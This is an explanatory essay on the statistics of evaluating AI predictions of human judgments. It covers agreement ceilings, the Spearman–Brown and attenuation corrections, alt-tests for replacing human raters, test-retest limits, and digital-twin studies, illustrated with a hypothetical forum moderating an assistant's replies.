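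*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to such trade-offs from 1,649 US adults. Each of its ten dilemmas set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with little savings has had a bad day at work and wants a resignation letter. The AI can write it immediately, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the user's finances, which the researchers count as more helpful.

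Judging by their choices across all ten dilemmas, only 19.2% of participants valued autonomy most. Yet 74% chose the option that favoured autonomy in a dilemma about satire. Both can be true because someone who cares most about safety can still put autonomy ahead of the value it competed with in that dilemma. But a prediction of the satire verdict based on the 19.2% figure would have been badly wrong.

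The forum could use this design to test predictions by estimating each member's priorities from nine dilemmas and predicting her choice in the tenth. The test would need several dilemmas for each pair of values. Mitic and colleagues used only one per pair, so a person's choice about the resignation letter could reflect how she weighs autonomy against helpfulness or just how she feels about people quitting their jobs.

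Asking people whether they like the principles is easier, but people could like a set of principles and still reject the verdicts it produces. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), for example, asked 51 people which of two AI-generated sets of principles they preferred, and asked another 50 to assess individual principles.

### Predicting acceptability from five qualities

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, report much higher accuracy than any of these studies. They surveyed 587 US adults about 100 ways to use or treat AI, including having it sort emails, having it launch nuclear weapons, and being rude to a voice assistant. They used five qualities to predict how acceptable people would find each one: whether it is risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduces accountability.

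The researchers withheld one application at a time. They ran a regression on the other 99 to estimate how much each quality adds to or subtracts from acceptability, then applied those weights to the qualities of the withheld application. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, meaning that their squared errors were 91.4% smaller than if the researchers had predicted the overall average every time. The published version, *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), has 589 participants and reports the same figure.

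However, the prediction depends on human ratings of the withheld application. Each participant ticked the qualities that applied to each of 12 applications, then rated how acceptable each one was. The qualities therefore came from the same people whose verdicts the researchers wanted to predict. To use this method on a new application, someone would have to survey people about its risks and benefits, and could just as easily ask them whether it was acceptable.

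Using the same people also inflates the accuracy. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot nanny may tick "risky" and "unnatural" to express that dislike. The qualities they tick would then partly restate their verdict, which is a form of leakage.

Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by separating people who found an application acceptable from those who found it unacceptable. They averaged the two groups' views of its qualities, so that an application could not look riskier merely because more people disliked it. The qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation. The researchers conclude that the true figure lies between 46.6% and 91.4%. The lower figure may be too low, because each application had only about 70 raters. A very unpopular one would have had few supporters, and their average view of its qualities would be noisy.

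The withheld applications may also have influenced the choice of qualities. From 12 candidates, the researchers selected the five that predicted best in a pilot survey, and 67 of the pilot's 88 applications were also on the main study's list. The effect is probably small with only five qualities, but it is the same kind of problem as testing a revised rule on the rankings that helped to select it.

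The weights also varied across domains. Among personal uses of AI, an application that everyone considered beneficial would rate 2.72 points higher on the seven-point scale than one that nobody did, if their other qualities were the same. For questions about how to treat AI systems, the difference was 0.26 points, a rough estimate because it comes from 20 applications. Still, the variation between domains suggests that the predictions would be less accurate if the researchers withheld a whole domain instead of one application at a time.

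Predictions of individual verdicts were much less accurate. For these, Eriksson and colleagues took the application's qualities from other participants and estimated how much each person cared about them from her other 11 ratings. The predictions correlated at 0.51 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.30 for a baseline that used only the person's usual level of acceptance, so the qualities do help predict what individuals think.

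But other people's acceptability ratings would probably have been even more useful. Differences between applications accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, which implies that the other participants' average rating of an application would correlate at about 0.6 with a person's own rating, without any information about the application's qualities. If other people are available to judge an application's qualities, it would be better to ask them how acceptable they find it.

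The five qualities can still help to explain a verdict. If members reject one of the assistant's replies, the moderators could find out whether members thought it was risky or dishonest, and change it accordingly. To predict verdicts without another survey, the moderators could have a language model judge the qualities instead of members. The model's mistakes would carry over into the predictions, so the moderators would have to test the whole procedure against held-out verdicts from members. The 91.4% would not apply to this procedure, because that figure relied on people's judgments of the qualities.

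## Ceilings set by disagreement between people

The more the forum's members disagree about a reply, the lower the best score a single predicted verdict can reach. For a yes-or-no question, the share of members who approve determines that ceiling.

### The best possible prediction of one member

Let p be the share of members who approve of a reply. For a randomly chosen member, a prediction of "approve" is right with probability p and "disapprove" with probability 1 − p. A model with no information about the individual member can do no better than predict the more common answer, so its accuracy ceiling is the larger of p and 1 − p. In the dizziness case, p is 0.7 and the ceiling is 70%.

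Researchers often report inter-rater agreement instead. Two randomly chosen members both approve with probability p² and both disapprove with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the dizziness case, this is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%.

| Share approving | Best single prediction is right | Two random members agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% |
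| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

In the dizziness case, a model that has identified only the majority judgment exceeds human agreement by 12 points, because any single member may belong to the minority and so predicts the others' judgments less reliably. The claim that a model agrees with people more often than they agree with one another is therefore weaker than it sounds. Inter-rater agreement, which Hitzig and colleagues plotted beside CoVal's win rates, is a useful reference point but not an upper limit on how often a model can agree with people.

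Over many replies, the ceiling is the average of the ceilings for the individual replies. If half of the replies split the members 90–10 and half split them 60–40, the best single verdicts are right 75% of the time, and two members agree 67% of the time. The moderators have to calculate the ceiling reply by reply, because they cannot work it out from the 67% alone. A 79–21 split on every reply would also produce 67% agreement, and if they assumed that split, they would set the ceiling four points too high.

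These ceilings do not apply to a model that predicts each member separately, which is limited only by how consistently each member answers.

### Estimating the ceiling from ten people

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers have only a few answers to each case, and they must use the same answers to find the majority and to measure how many people agree with it. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, therefore calculated a lower and an upper estimate of the ceiling. Their 100 participants chose which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and the researchers tested whether nine language models predicted those choices. The participants were in ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group judged the same pairs.

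For the lower estimate, the researchers predicted each participant's choice from the majority vote of the other nine. This estimate tends to be too low because nine people sometimes have a different majority from the population they come from. For the upper estimate, the researchers included the participant's own choice in the vote. No set of single answers could score higher on that sample, but the estimate tends to be too high because each person's answer helps predict itself.

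With ten people, the two methods give different scores only on cases that split the group five to five. Leaving out any one person then produces a majority of five to four against her, so the lower method is wrong about all ten people, while the upper method is right about five.

If ten forum members judged many replies, each with a true approval rate of 70%, the lower estimate of the ceiling would average 66% and the upper one 71%. With three members per reply, the estimates would average 58% and 79%, assuming a coin toss when the other two disagree. A model score of 68% would then fall between the two estimates, so it wouldn't show whether the model had reached the ceiling.

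On randomly chosen pairs of sentences, Golan and colleagues could not tell the models apart. Even a crude model that counts two-word sequences did quite well, because all the models tended to rank the same sentence higher. So the researchers searched for pairs on which two models disagreed, since at least one of them had to be wrong. On those pairs, six of the nine models scored significantly below the lower estimate of the ceiling. When a program rewrote pairs to sharpen the disagreement, every model except GPT-2 scored significantly below it.

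The method suits the forum, even though these models are old and judging how likely a sentence is has little to do with approving of an assistant's conduct. If two candidate models both reach the ceiling on ordinary replies, the moderators can ask members about the replies on which the models disagree. They would need to recalculate the ceiling for those replies, because members may agree less about them. In the sentence study, at least nine of ten people made the same choice on 52% of the random pairs but on only 37% of the natural pairs on which the models disagreed.

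### The ceiling for an average rating

The ceiling takes a different form when people give ratings and the model predicts the average. Suppose members rate replies from 0 to 10. The replies differ in true popularity, with a variance of 1 between their average ratings. Members also differ over any one reply, with a variance of 4 between their individual ratings. Averaging n members' ratings divides that second variance by n, so the reliability of the average is:

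reliability = between-case variance / (between-case variance + within-case variance / n)

With ten raters, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.4), or 0.71. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study that uses human ratings of meaning, explains that this is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of ten raters. Because both averages contain noise and a perfect prediction contains none, the prediction correlates more strongly with a group's average than another group's average does. The maximum correlation for a prediction is the square root of the reliability, or 0.85 for ten raters. For a hundred raters, the reliability is 0.96 and the maximum correlation is 0.98.

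Comparing a model with human agreement can mislead here too. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.80 with the average judgment of ten members would beat the 0.71 correlation between two groups of ten, but still fall short of the 0.85 that a perfect model could reach.

The moderators can estimate how well the model would correlate with noise-free averages by dividing the observed correlation by its maximum. For averages of ten members' judgments, where the maximum is 0.85, a correlation of 0.76 becomes 0.76 / 0.85, or about 0.9. If the moderators underestimate the reliability of the averages, they will set the maximum too low and the corrected correlation will be too high.

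They can plan the number of raters from a small pilot. Let r be the correlation between two single members' ratings of the same replies, which is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, for the forum. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of n raters as nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by AI models, applies the formula to existing ratings of creativity. The single-rater correlation there is 0.39, so eight ratings per drawing give a reliability of 0.84. *PainterBench* also rearranges the formula to find the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.75, which is 3(1 − r)/r, rounded up. For a reliability of 0.90, the 3 becomes a 9. The forum would need 12 raters to reach 0.75 and 36 to reach 0.90.

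A pilot study's estimate of r is uncertain, so it is safer to plan from the low end of its range. *PainterBench* plans to collect 12 ratings per question, which keeps reliability above 0.75 even at the lower bounds of the pilot estimates.

The number of raters needed also depends on whether they see context. In *SCRIBE*, a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item out of context but 25 to 29 in context. One possible reason comes from an earlier experiment in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020), in which people rated how natural sentences sounded, either alone or after a paragraph of text. After a paragraph, people rated bad sentences slightly higher and good ones slightly lower. If context brings the items' average ratings closer together and people disagree as much as before, reliability falls. The forum's moderators have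 to show members the conversation around a reply, so their pilot should include it.

### More raters or more cases

Suppose the moderators can collect 4,000 judgments, which they could spread over many replies or concentrate on a few. The table assumes that the model's predictions would correlate at 0.8 with the members' true average ratings, that different members judge each reply, and that the moderators know the reliability. The last column is for a yes-or-no question about a reply that 70% of members approve of.

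| Design | Maximum correlation | Margin of error on the corrected correlation | Margin of error on one reply's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 replies, 1 rater each | 0.45 | ±0.06 | no useful estimate |
| 400 replies, 10 raters each | 0.85 | ±0.06 | ±28 points |
| 40 replies, 100 raters each | 0.98 | ±0.12 | ±9 points |

For estimating how well the model orders replies in general, 400 replies with ten raters each are about twice as informative as 40 replies with a hundred raters each. The higher ceiling of the 40-reply design does not make up for its narrow range of cases. Using one rater per reply gains nothing further and leaves the moderators unable to estimate the reliability that the correction requires. Ten raters are far too few, however, to check a predicted approval rate for a particular reply.

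This dependence on purpose helps explain why published advice conflicts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends rating more items, because rankings of translation systems were more stable when documents were each rated once than when half as many were rated twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for comparisons between AI models. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible.

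Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much the number of ratings needed to compare two models depends on the measure. They resampled real ratings to simulate one model that answered just as the human raters did and another with a fraction of its answers randomly altered. They then looked for the fewest ratings needed to tell the two apart reliably. One data set, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety.

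When the researchers altered 30% of the answers and compared only the most common answer to each conversation, they needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 per conversation. When they compared the full spread of answers, they needed only 1,000, with 100 per conversation. Both numbers per conversation are far above the usual three to five ratings per item. On a set of social media comments rated for toxicity, however, one rating per comment worked best for comparing the most common answers.

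The DICES result implies that ten conversations can be enough, but the forum should not rely on so few. The simulated errors were spread at random across all the conversations, so any ten would show which model was worse. A real model might make most of its errors on privacy, and a sample of ten replies could easily include none on that topic.

Pandita and colleagues also show that ignoring repeated ratings by the same people can make results look more certain than they are. With 5,000 DICES ratings, the comparison of most common answers had a p-value of 0.019 when they treated the raters of each conversation as unrelated, and 0.045 when they tracked who had rated what. For the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, tracking raters increased the required number of ratings from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. Similarly, if 100 forum members each judge 40 replies,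 the moderators have 4,000 judgments from only 100 people, and one unusually strict member lowers the scores of 40 replies.

Choosing between models takes less data than reporting a precise score. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compares speech systems for Indian languages, rankings stabilized at roughly 100 to 200 raters, but small score differences between neighbouring systems remained uncertain.

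### Closer to the average than any participant

Some researchers compare a model with individual people instead of a calculated ceiling. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. It used ratings from 555 US participants, who had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario had about 40 ratings.

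The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired, to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario. They took the mean of five estimates per scenario. These means explained 89% of the variance in the human averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. All 555 participants gave ratings that were further from the human averages than the model's estimates were. When the researchers rounded the estimates to whole numbers, which participants had to use, the model was still closer than 553 of them.

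They repeated the test with three models that were newer at the time. With whole-number estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 closer than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96.0%.

The model estimated an average, while the participants gave their own views, so beating every participant does not necessarily mean that the model reached a ceiling. A woman who knows that most Americans disapprove of kissing at the movies, but does not mind it herself, counts as inaccurate when she answers honestly. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared norm. They also acknowledge the difference and suggest giving people the same task as the model.

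A 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, compared six models with 320 people, all estimating the average ratings of the same 555 scenarios. The models clearly outperformed the average person, so the mismatch between the tasks does not fully explain their advantage. People often gave extreme answers, treating a behaviour as simply right or wrong, even though they were asked to estimate a population average.

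Even so, one person's guess is a weak standard, because the moderators' alternative to a model is a survey. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large a survey the model could replace. Strimling and colleagues report a median standard error of 0.32 for their averages. Each scenario had 40 ratings, so individual ratings of the same scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, one person's rating was typically about 1.6 points from the average. Even a perfect prediction of the true averages would have missed the measured ones by about 0.26 points, because an average of 40 ratings still contains some noise.

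GPT-4.5's 0.68 is much lower than 1.6 but well above 0.26. On the same assumptions, the average of six or seven participants would have been about as accurate as the model. That accuracy is valuable when the alternative is asking nobody, but it is no reason to prefer the model to a survey of 40 people. Readers told only that the model "outperformed 100% of humans" would not know this.

### Mistakes that models have in common

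The people in the follow-up study made different mistakes from one another, so averaging their estimates greatly improved accuracy. The models made similar mistakes across repeated runs and across different models, so averaging their estimates helped little.

Strimling and colleagues had already found signs of this. They took each model's error on every scenario, positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate, and correlated the errors of each pair of models. The six correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. The researchers compared all the models with the same human averages, so some of the correlation comes from noise in those averages. But at about 40 ratings per scenario, that noise would account for a correlation of only about 0.1.

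Averaging predictions helps less when their errors are correlated. If m predictors have errors with equal variance V, and every pair of errors has correlation c, the error of their average has variance V × (c + (1 − c)/m). With independent errors (c = 0), averaging 25 predictors reduces the typical error to a fifth of a single predictor's. With a correlation of 0.49, averaging four models reduces it by about 21%, and adding more models with the same correlation can't bring the total reduction above about 30%.

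All four models overestimated how appropriate people consider kissing at the movies, with estimates from 6.11 to 7.53 against a human average of 4.57. All four underestimated mumbling at the movies, which people rated 4.00 and no model rated above 1.92. The researchers suggest that the models treated mumbling as bad in general and missed that it is the considerate way to speak during a film. People rated reading in church 6.43, perhaps because they thought of hymns and scripture, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Two of the other models also underestimated the rating, while GPT-5 overestimated it.

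Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a prediction about the forum is right. Suppose every leading model underestimates how much patients appreciate a referral to a pharmacist. The moderators might check one model's prediction for the dizziness reply against three others and find that all four predict disapproval. Looking for replies on which the models disagree would not reveal this mistake, because all the models make it. Golan and colleagues note that their method needs a supplement to find failures common to all models. The moderators have to ask members about some replies even when the models all agree.

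The follow-up found that combining human and model estimates worked substantially better than using either kind alone, because people and models made different mistakes. If the rough calculation above applied to the forum, and the model's errors were unrelated to the members', adding the model's estimate to ten members' ratings would help about as much as asking six or seven more members. Running the model again would add little, but the moderators can always ask more members.

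### Tests for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with individuals into a statistical test of whether a model may replace a rater. The alt-test, as it is called, requires at least three people who have judged the same 50 to 100 cases.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have each judged 100 of the assistant's replies. The moderators leave Anna out and compare both her answers and the model's with Ben's and Carla's. They calculate the proportion of replies on which the model matches Ben and Carla at least as well as Anna does, and the proportion on which Anna matches them at least as well as the model does. The model "wins" against Anna if its proportion is significantly higher than hers minus an allowance, which is made because a model is cheaper than a person. The moderators repeat this for Ben and Carla,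 and correct for having run three tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten data sets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some style of prompt.

A model can pass the test for the same reason that a majority prediction beats inter-rater agreement. Suppose 70% of the forum's members approve of each of the 100 replies, and the model approves of every reply regardless of its content. The model would match the other two raters at least as well as Anna does on about 97% of replies, and she would match them at least as well as the model does on about 85%. The model would probably pass even with no allowance for cost. Calderon and colleagues propose modified versions of the test for data in which one answer dominates and for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter, and the forum would need both.

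*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If members approve of 70% of replies overall, two judgments picked at random from the whole data set differ 42% of the time. If two members' judgments of the same reply differ only 21% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. If those judgments also differ 42% of the time, alpha is 0, even though the members agree on 58% of replies.

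He and colleagues calculate alpha for the human group, then replace each person in turn with the model and calculate it again. They repeat this on many random resamples of the cases to see how much the difference varies. Two one-sided tests then check whether the model changes alpha by less than a set margin in either direction. A low p-value here supports equivalence, whereas in most tests it is evidence of a difference. The model passed on a set of film ratings, with a p-value of 0.004. It did not pass on political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, where the p-value was 0.155. The PolitiFact data therefore did not establish equivalence, but they did not prove a difference either.

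Both tests need the same people to judge every case, which is impractical for a forum where each member judges a few replies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of cases and three human answers to each case, replaces one of the three with the model's answer, and compares alpha before and after. By default, the model may increase disagreement by up to 10%, and any decrease is allowed. If the members' alpha is 0.5, their disagreement is also 0.5, which may rise to 0.55, lowering alpha to 0.45.

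In this test, 18 models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and data set with a standard prompt, and in 47% with each model's best prompt. About 100 cases were often enough for the test. The results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set of persuasiveness ratings. The researchers could check the test's verdicts on a set of images with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

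The researchers recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when alpha fell below 0.1, because the permitted drop in alpha grows as people disagree more. When alpha meets the recommended minimum, a model can't pass by approving every reply. If members approve of 70% of replies overall and their alpha is 0.2, putting that model in a panel of three would reduce alpha to about 0.03, far below the permitted 0.12. But most of the data sets in which people chose between AI-generated outputs had an alpha below 0.2, and the forum's data might too. A pass would then mean little more than that the model agrees with people about as poorly as they agree with one another.

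When a model passes with adequate human agreement, the moderators have grounds to use its answer in place of one more rater from the same pool, on the same kind of reply, with the same model and prompt. They should not replace the whole panel with copies of the model, because three runs of one model lack the partly independent errors of three members. The tests also cannot detect a mistake that the model shares with the human raters. Because Omar and colleagues pool all the raters, a model can pass while fitting a smaller group badly. Of the four models that passed on the DICES conversations, three failed for one of the demographic groups.

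Which test to use depends on what the moderators need. If they want the typical verdict, higher agreement is welcome, because a model that always gave the majority's answer would be more useful than a randomly chosen member. If they want to preserve the range of opinion, such a model is a poor substitute for a member, and the equivalence test is more suitable because it also rejects models that make the panel too uniform. Neither test checks a predicted approval rate, because the model gives only one answer per case.

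## Ceilings set by people's own inconsistency over time

Members' inconsistency over time limits a model's accuracy even when it predicts each member separately. Researchers measure this inconsistency with test-retest agreement. If the woman with the blood-pressure tablets approves of the assistant's reply tonight but disapproves when the moderators ask her again in two weeks, a single prediction cannot match both answers.

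### 1,052 people and their own second answers

Park and colleagues retested the participants in their simulation study two weeks after the first round, repeating the General Social Survey, the personality questionnaire and the five economic games, but not the interview. The recruitment firm counted 1,458 people who finished the first round, and the study covers the 1,052 who also finished the second. If people who come back answer more carefully than people who drop out, the retest results make the public look slightly more consistent than it is.

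The researchers scored predictions on 150 of the survey questions, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the participant's first answer exactly. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first column of figures.

| Predictor | Answers matched | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the gap between the most common answer and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | below 0 |
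| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with the same material, trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

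Predictions based on a person's age, gender, race, ideology and party were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The interview raised accuracy by nine points, and so did the person's other survey answers. Using both raised it by about three more. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so much of the interview was redundant.

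A conventional statistical method based on decision trees did about as well as the best prompted simulation, without using a language model. It predicted each answer from the person's other survey answers and demographics, and matched 72.6% of answers after learning from about 840 other participants, or 69.8% after learning from only 200. So if the forum's moderators can ask 200 members about a reply, they may not need a language model to predict what the others think. The simulations are more useful for a reply that nobody has judged.

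The simulations predicted people's choices in the economic games poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by an average of 0.27 when the simulations had only demographics, and by 0.29 when they had the interview and survey answers. A prediction of the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. In the retest, participants' choices differed from their first ones by 0.21, so even a simulation as accurate as the retest would have been only slightly more accurate than predicting the average.

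The games also show how much a ceiling depends on the measure. For each participant, Park and colleagues correlated the five choices in the first round with the five in the second, and the average correlation was 0.90. It is high mainly because some games draw larger amounts from nearly everybody. The researchers then correlated the two rounds across people, one game at a time, which measures whether the generous participants stayed generous. That correlation averaged 0.44. The simulations with interview and survey answers scored 0.45 on the first measure and 0.11 on the second.

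### One accuracy, several scales

The first version of the study used GPT-4o and had a more striking headline result. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simulations replicated participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves two weeks later. On the 150 questions in the current version, the GPT-4o simulations built from interviews matched 65.6% of answers, though a reader could easily take the earlier figure to mean that 85% of the predictions were right.

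The 85% is a normalised accuracy, which is a model's accuracy divided by people's test-retest agreement. This is reasonable because a model should not be penalised for failing to predict answers that people don't repeat. The best prompted simulation in the current version scores 0.92, but a score this close to 1 can overstate how well a model predicts individuals. Always giving the most common answer scores 0.75 without any information about the individual, and random guessing scores 0.44.

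The last column of the table uses a scale that starts from the most common answer:

share of the gap = (model's accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (retest agreement − baseline accuracy)

The best prompted simulation scores (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 0.67. Predicting the most common answer scores 0. The simulation that had only demographics scored 0.76 on the normalised scale, but the same predictions score 0.05 here, so demographics told the model almost nothing about how individuals differ.

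Researchers also have to decide whether to divide the averages or to divide person by person and then average. The choice changes the result by 0.01 at most for the survey questions, but matters much more for the personality questionnaire. The best simulation's profiles of participants' five personality traits correlated with the real ones at 0.86, and the participants' retest correlation was 0.95. Dividing 0.86 by 0.95 gives 0.91, but the study's published normalised figure is 1.00.

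Averaging individual ratios can produce such a result, because people with unstable answers get very high ratios. Suppose the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with both Anna's and Ben's answers. Anna's retest correlation is 1.0 and Ben's is 0.5, so their ratios are 0.8 and 1.6. The average is 1.2, although the model predicted both people equally well. Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy and retest agreement side by side in their main results, so readers can choose their own scale.

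### How a perfect prediction can beat a retest

A model's accuracy can exceed people's retest agreement. Both answers in a retest are affected by the person's inconsistency, but a model's prediction can be consistent, so only the answer it is scored against varies. Accuracy can exceed the agreement between two members for the same reason.

Suppose a member gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability q, independently each time she is asked. Her answers on two occasions match if both are her usual answer or neither is, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². A model that always predicts her usual answer is right with probability q. If q is 0.9, she agrees with herself 82% of the time and the model agrees with her 90% of the time.

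The formula can also be run backwards. If A is the retest agreement, then:

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 79.5% gives a q of about 0.88. If every answer in the survey worked this way, a perfect model could match about 88% of them. The best prompted simulation would then have closed 46% of the gap between the most common answer and the ceiling, instead of 67%.

However, people would also repeat 79.5% of their answers if they never changed 59% of them and chose the other 41% by tossing a coin, because they would repeat all of the first group and half of the second. A perfect model would also predict all of the first group and half of the second correctly, so its ceiling would be 79.5% too. For yes-or-no questions, the ceiling can be anywhere between these two values, and a single retest cannot show where.

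Most of the 150 questions offered more than two options, which can raise the upper value slightly. The formula fits the 52 yes-or-no questions best. People repeated 88.4% of their answers to these questions, so the ceiling is between 88% and about 94%. The best prompted simulation matched 83.8%.

A model can exceed retest agreement. One question asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. In an item-by-item analysis of the GPT-4o simulations, the predictions matched 97% of first answers, or 1.05 times the retest agreement, which implies that participants gave the same answer both times about 92% of the time. The interview had asked almost the same question, so the answer leaked to the model. But the result shows that a model can reach a normalised accuracy above 1 without any special insight into people, by avoiding some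 of the slips they make when answering.

The formula sets the ceiling too high if members remember their first answers and repeat them to seem consistent, because agreement between the two rounds rises without the first answers becoming any easier to predict. It sets the ceiling too low if some members really change their minds between rounds, because agreement falls even though their first answers were no harder to predict.

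### Correcting a correlation for noise on both sides

For correlations, researchers can use Spearman's correction for attenuation, which estimates how strongly two measurements would correlate if neither contained noise. The previous section divided a correlation by the square root of the reliability of people's average ratings. Spearman's correction does the same for both sides:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(people's reliability × model's reliability)

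Park and colleagues applied the correction to survey questions with ordered answers, such as "too little", "about right" and "too much". They first estimated the correlation between the continuous opinions that presumably lie behind these answers. For the simulations with interview and survey answers, this correlation was 0.64. People's own retest correlation was 0.76, and the simulations' correlation with a second run of themselves was about 0.98. The corrected value is 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98), or 0.74. On yes-or-no questions, the correction raised the value from 0.76 to 0.82.

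The 0.74 estimates how well the simulations track people's stable opinions. To judge how closely a prediction will match the answer a member gives next week, the forum needs the uncorrected 0.64, because the member's answer will still contain noise.

Correcting for the model's noise is harder to justify than correcting for people's. GPT-4o answered less consistently than Claude Opus 5.5, so it received a larger correction. Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate on the survey before correction, but the two models were indistinguishable afterward. The corrected figure would be relevant if the moderators planned to run GPT-4o many times and average its predictions, but a single run includes the noise. To choose between models, they should leave the model's reliability out of the formula.

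As with average ratings, a reliability estimate that is too low inflates the corrected figure. If people's reliability is 0.8 but a small pilot estimates it at 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 with a noise-free model is corrected to 0.85 instead of 0.67. With a low enough estimate, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. So the moderators should also publish the uncorrected figure and the uncertainty in the reliability estimate.

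Spearman's formula also assumes that the noise in people's answers is uncorrelated with the noise in the model's predictions. This may not hold when the interview and the survey take place on the same day. A participant in a gloomy mood might describe her life more negatively in the interview and then answer the survey more negatively too. Predictions based on the interview transcript would reflect that mood, which would raise the model's measured accuracy.

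When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against participants' second answers instead of their first, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7% for simulations given interview and survey answers, but by only 0.1 points for those given demographics alone. This suggests that about two points of the richer simulations' accuracy came from information that fitted the first round better than the second, because moods passed or people changed their minds. The forum can avoid overstating its model's accuracy by collecting the held-out judgments on a later day than the judgments it shows the model.

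### A consistent model is not an accurate one

The researchers ran the simulations a second time for 200 participants. When given interview and survey answers, the simulations answered 95% of the survey questions the same way both times, while the participants themselves repeated 80% of their answers. The simulations' higher consistency doesn't show that they were more accurate about the participants' opinions than the participants were, because a program that approves of every reply would be 100% consistent.

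High consistency can be useful, because a moderator who runs the model twice will get nearly the same report. But it also means that a second run will seldom reveal a mistake. Consistency also varies by model. GPT-4o's interview simulations repeated only 79% of their answers, slightly fewer than the people they simulated did.

### Similar percentages from a different measure

Toubia and colleagues collected a public data set for testing digital twins. In three rounds in early 2025, 2,058 US participants answered about 500 questions, including personality scales, reasoning tests and classic experiments on biased judgment. About two weeks after the third round, the participants repeated the experiments and a survey about buying products at various prices. Each person saw the same version as before, so differences in wording could not explain why an answer changed.

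The average test-retest accuracy over 17 tasks was 81.72%, which Toubia and colleagues describe as in line with other work, including the study by Park and colleagues. But the two studies measured agreement differently. Toubia and colleagues required an exact match only on yes-or-no questions. On the rest, they gave partial credit by subtracting from 1 the distance between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who answers 4 the first time and 3 the second scores 75%, but would score zero in the study by Park and colleagues.

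Partial credit makes sense for ratings, but it raises the score of uninformative predictions. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, predicting 3 for everyone scores 70%. The baseline depends on how the answers are distributed and how many questions are yes-or-no, so researchers have to calculate it for each task.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built twins from the same data with six newer models. Their average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, compared with 71.72% for the original twins. Dividing the best result by the retest accuracy gives 0.88, which looks almost as good as the survey simulations.

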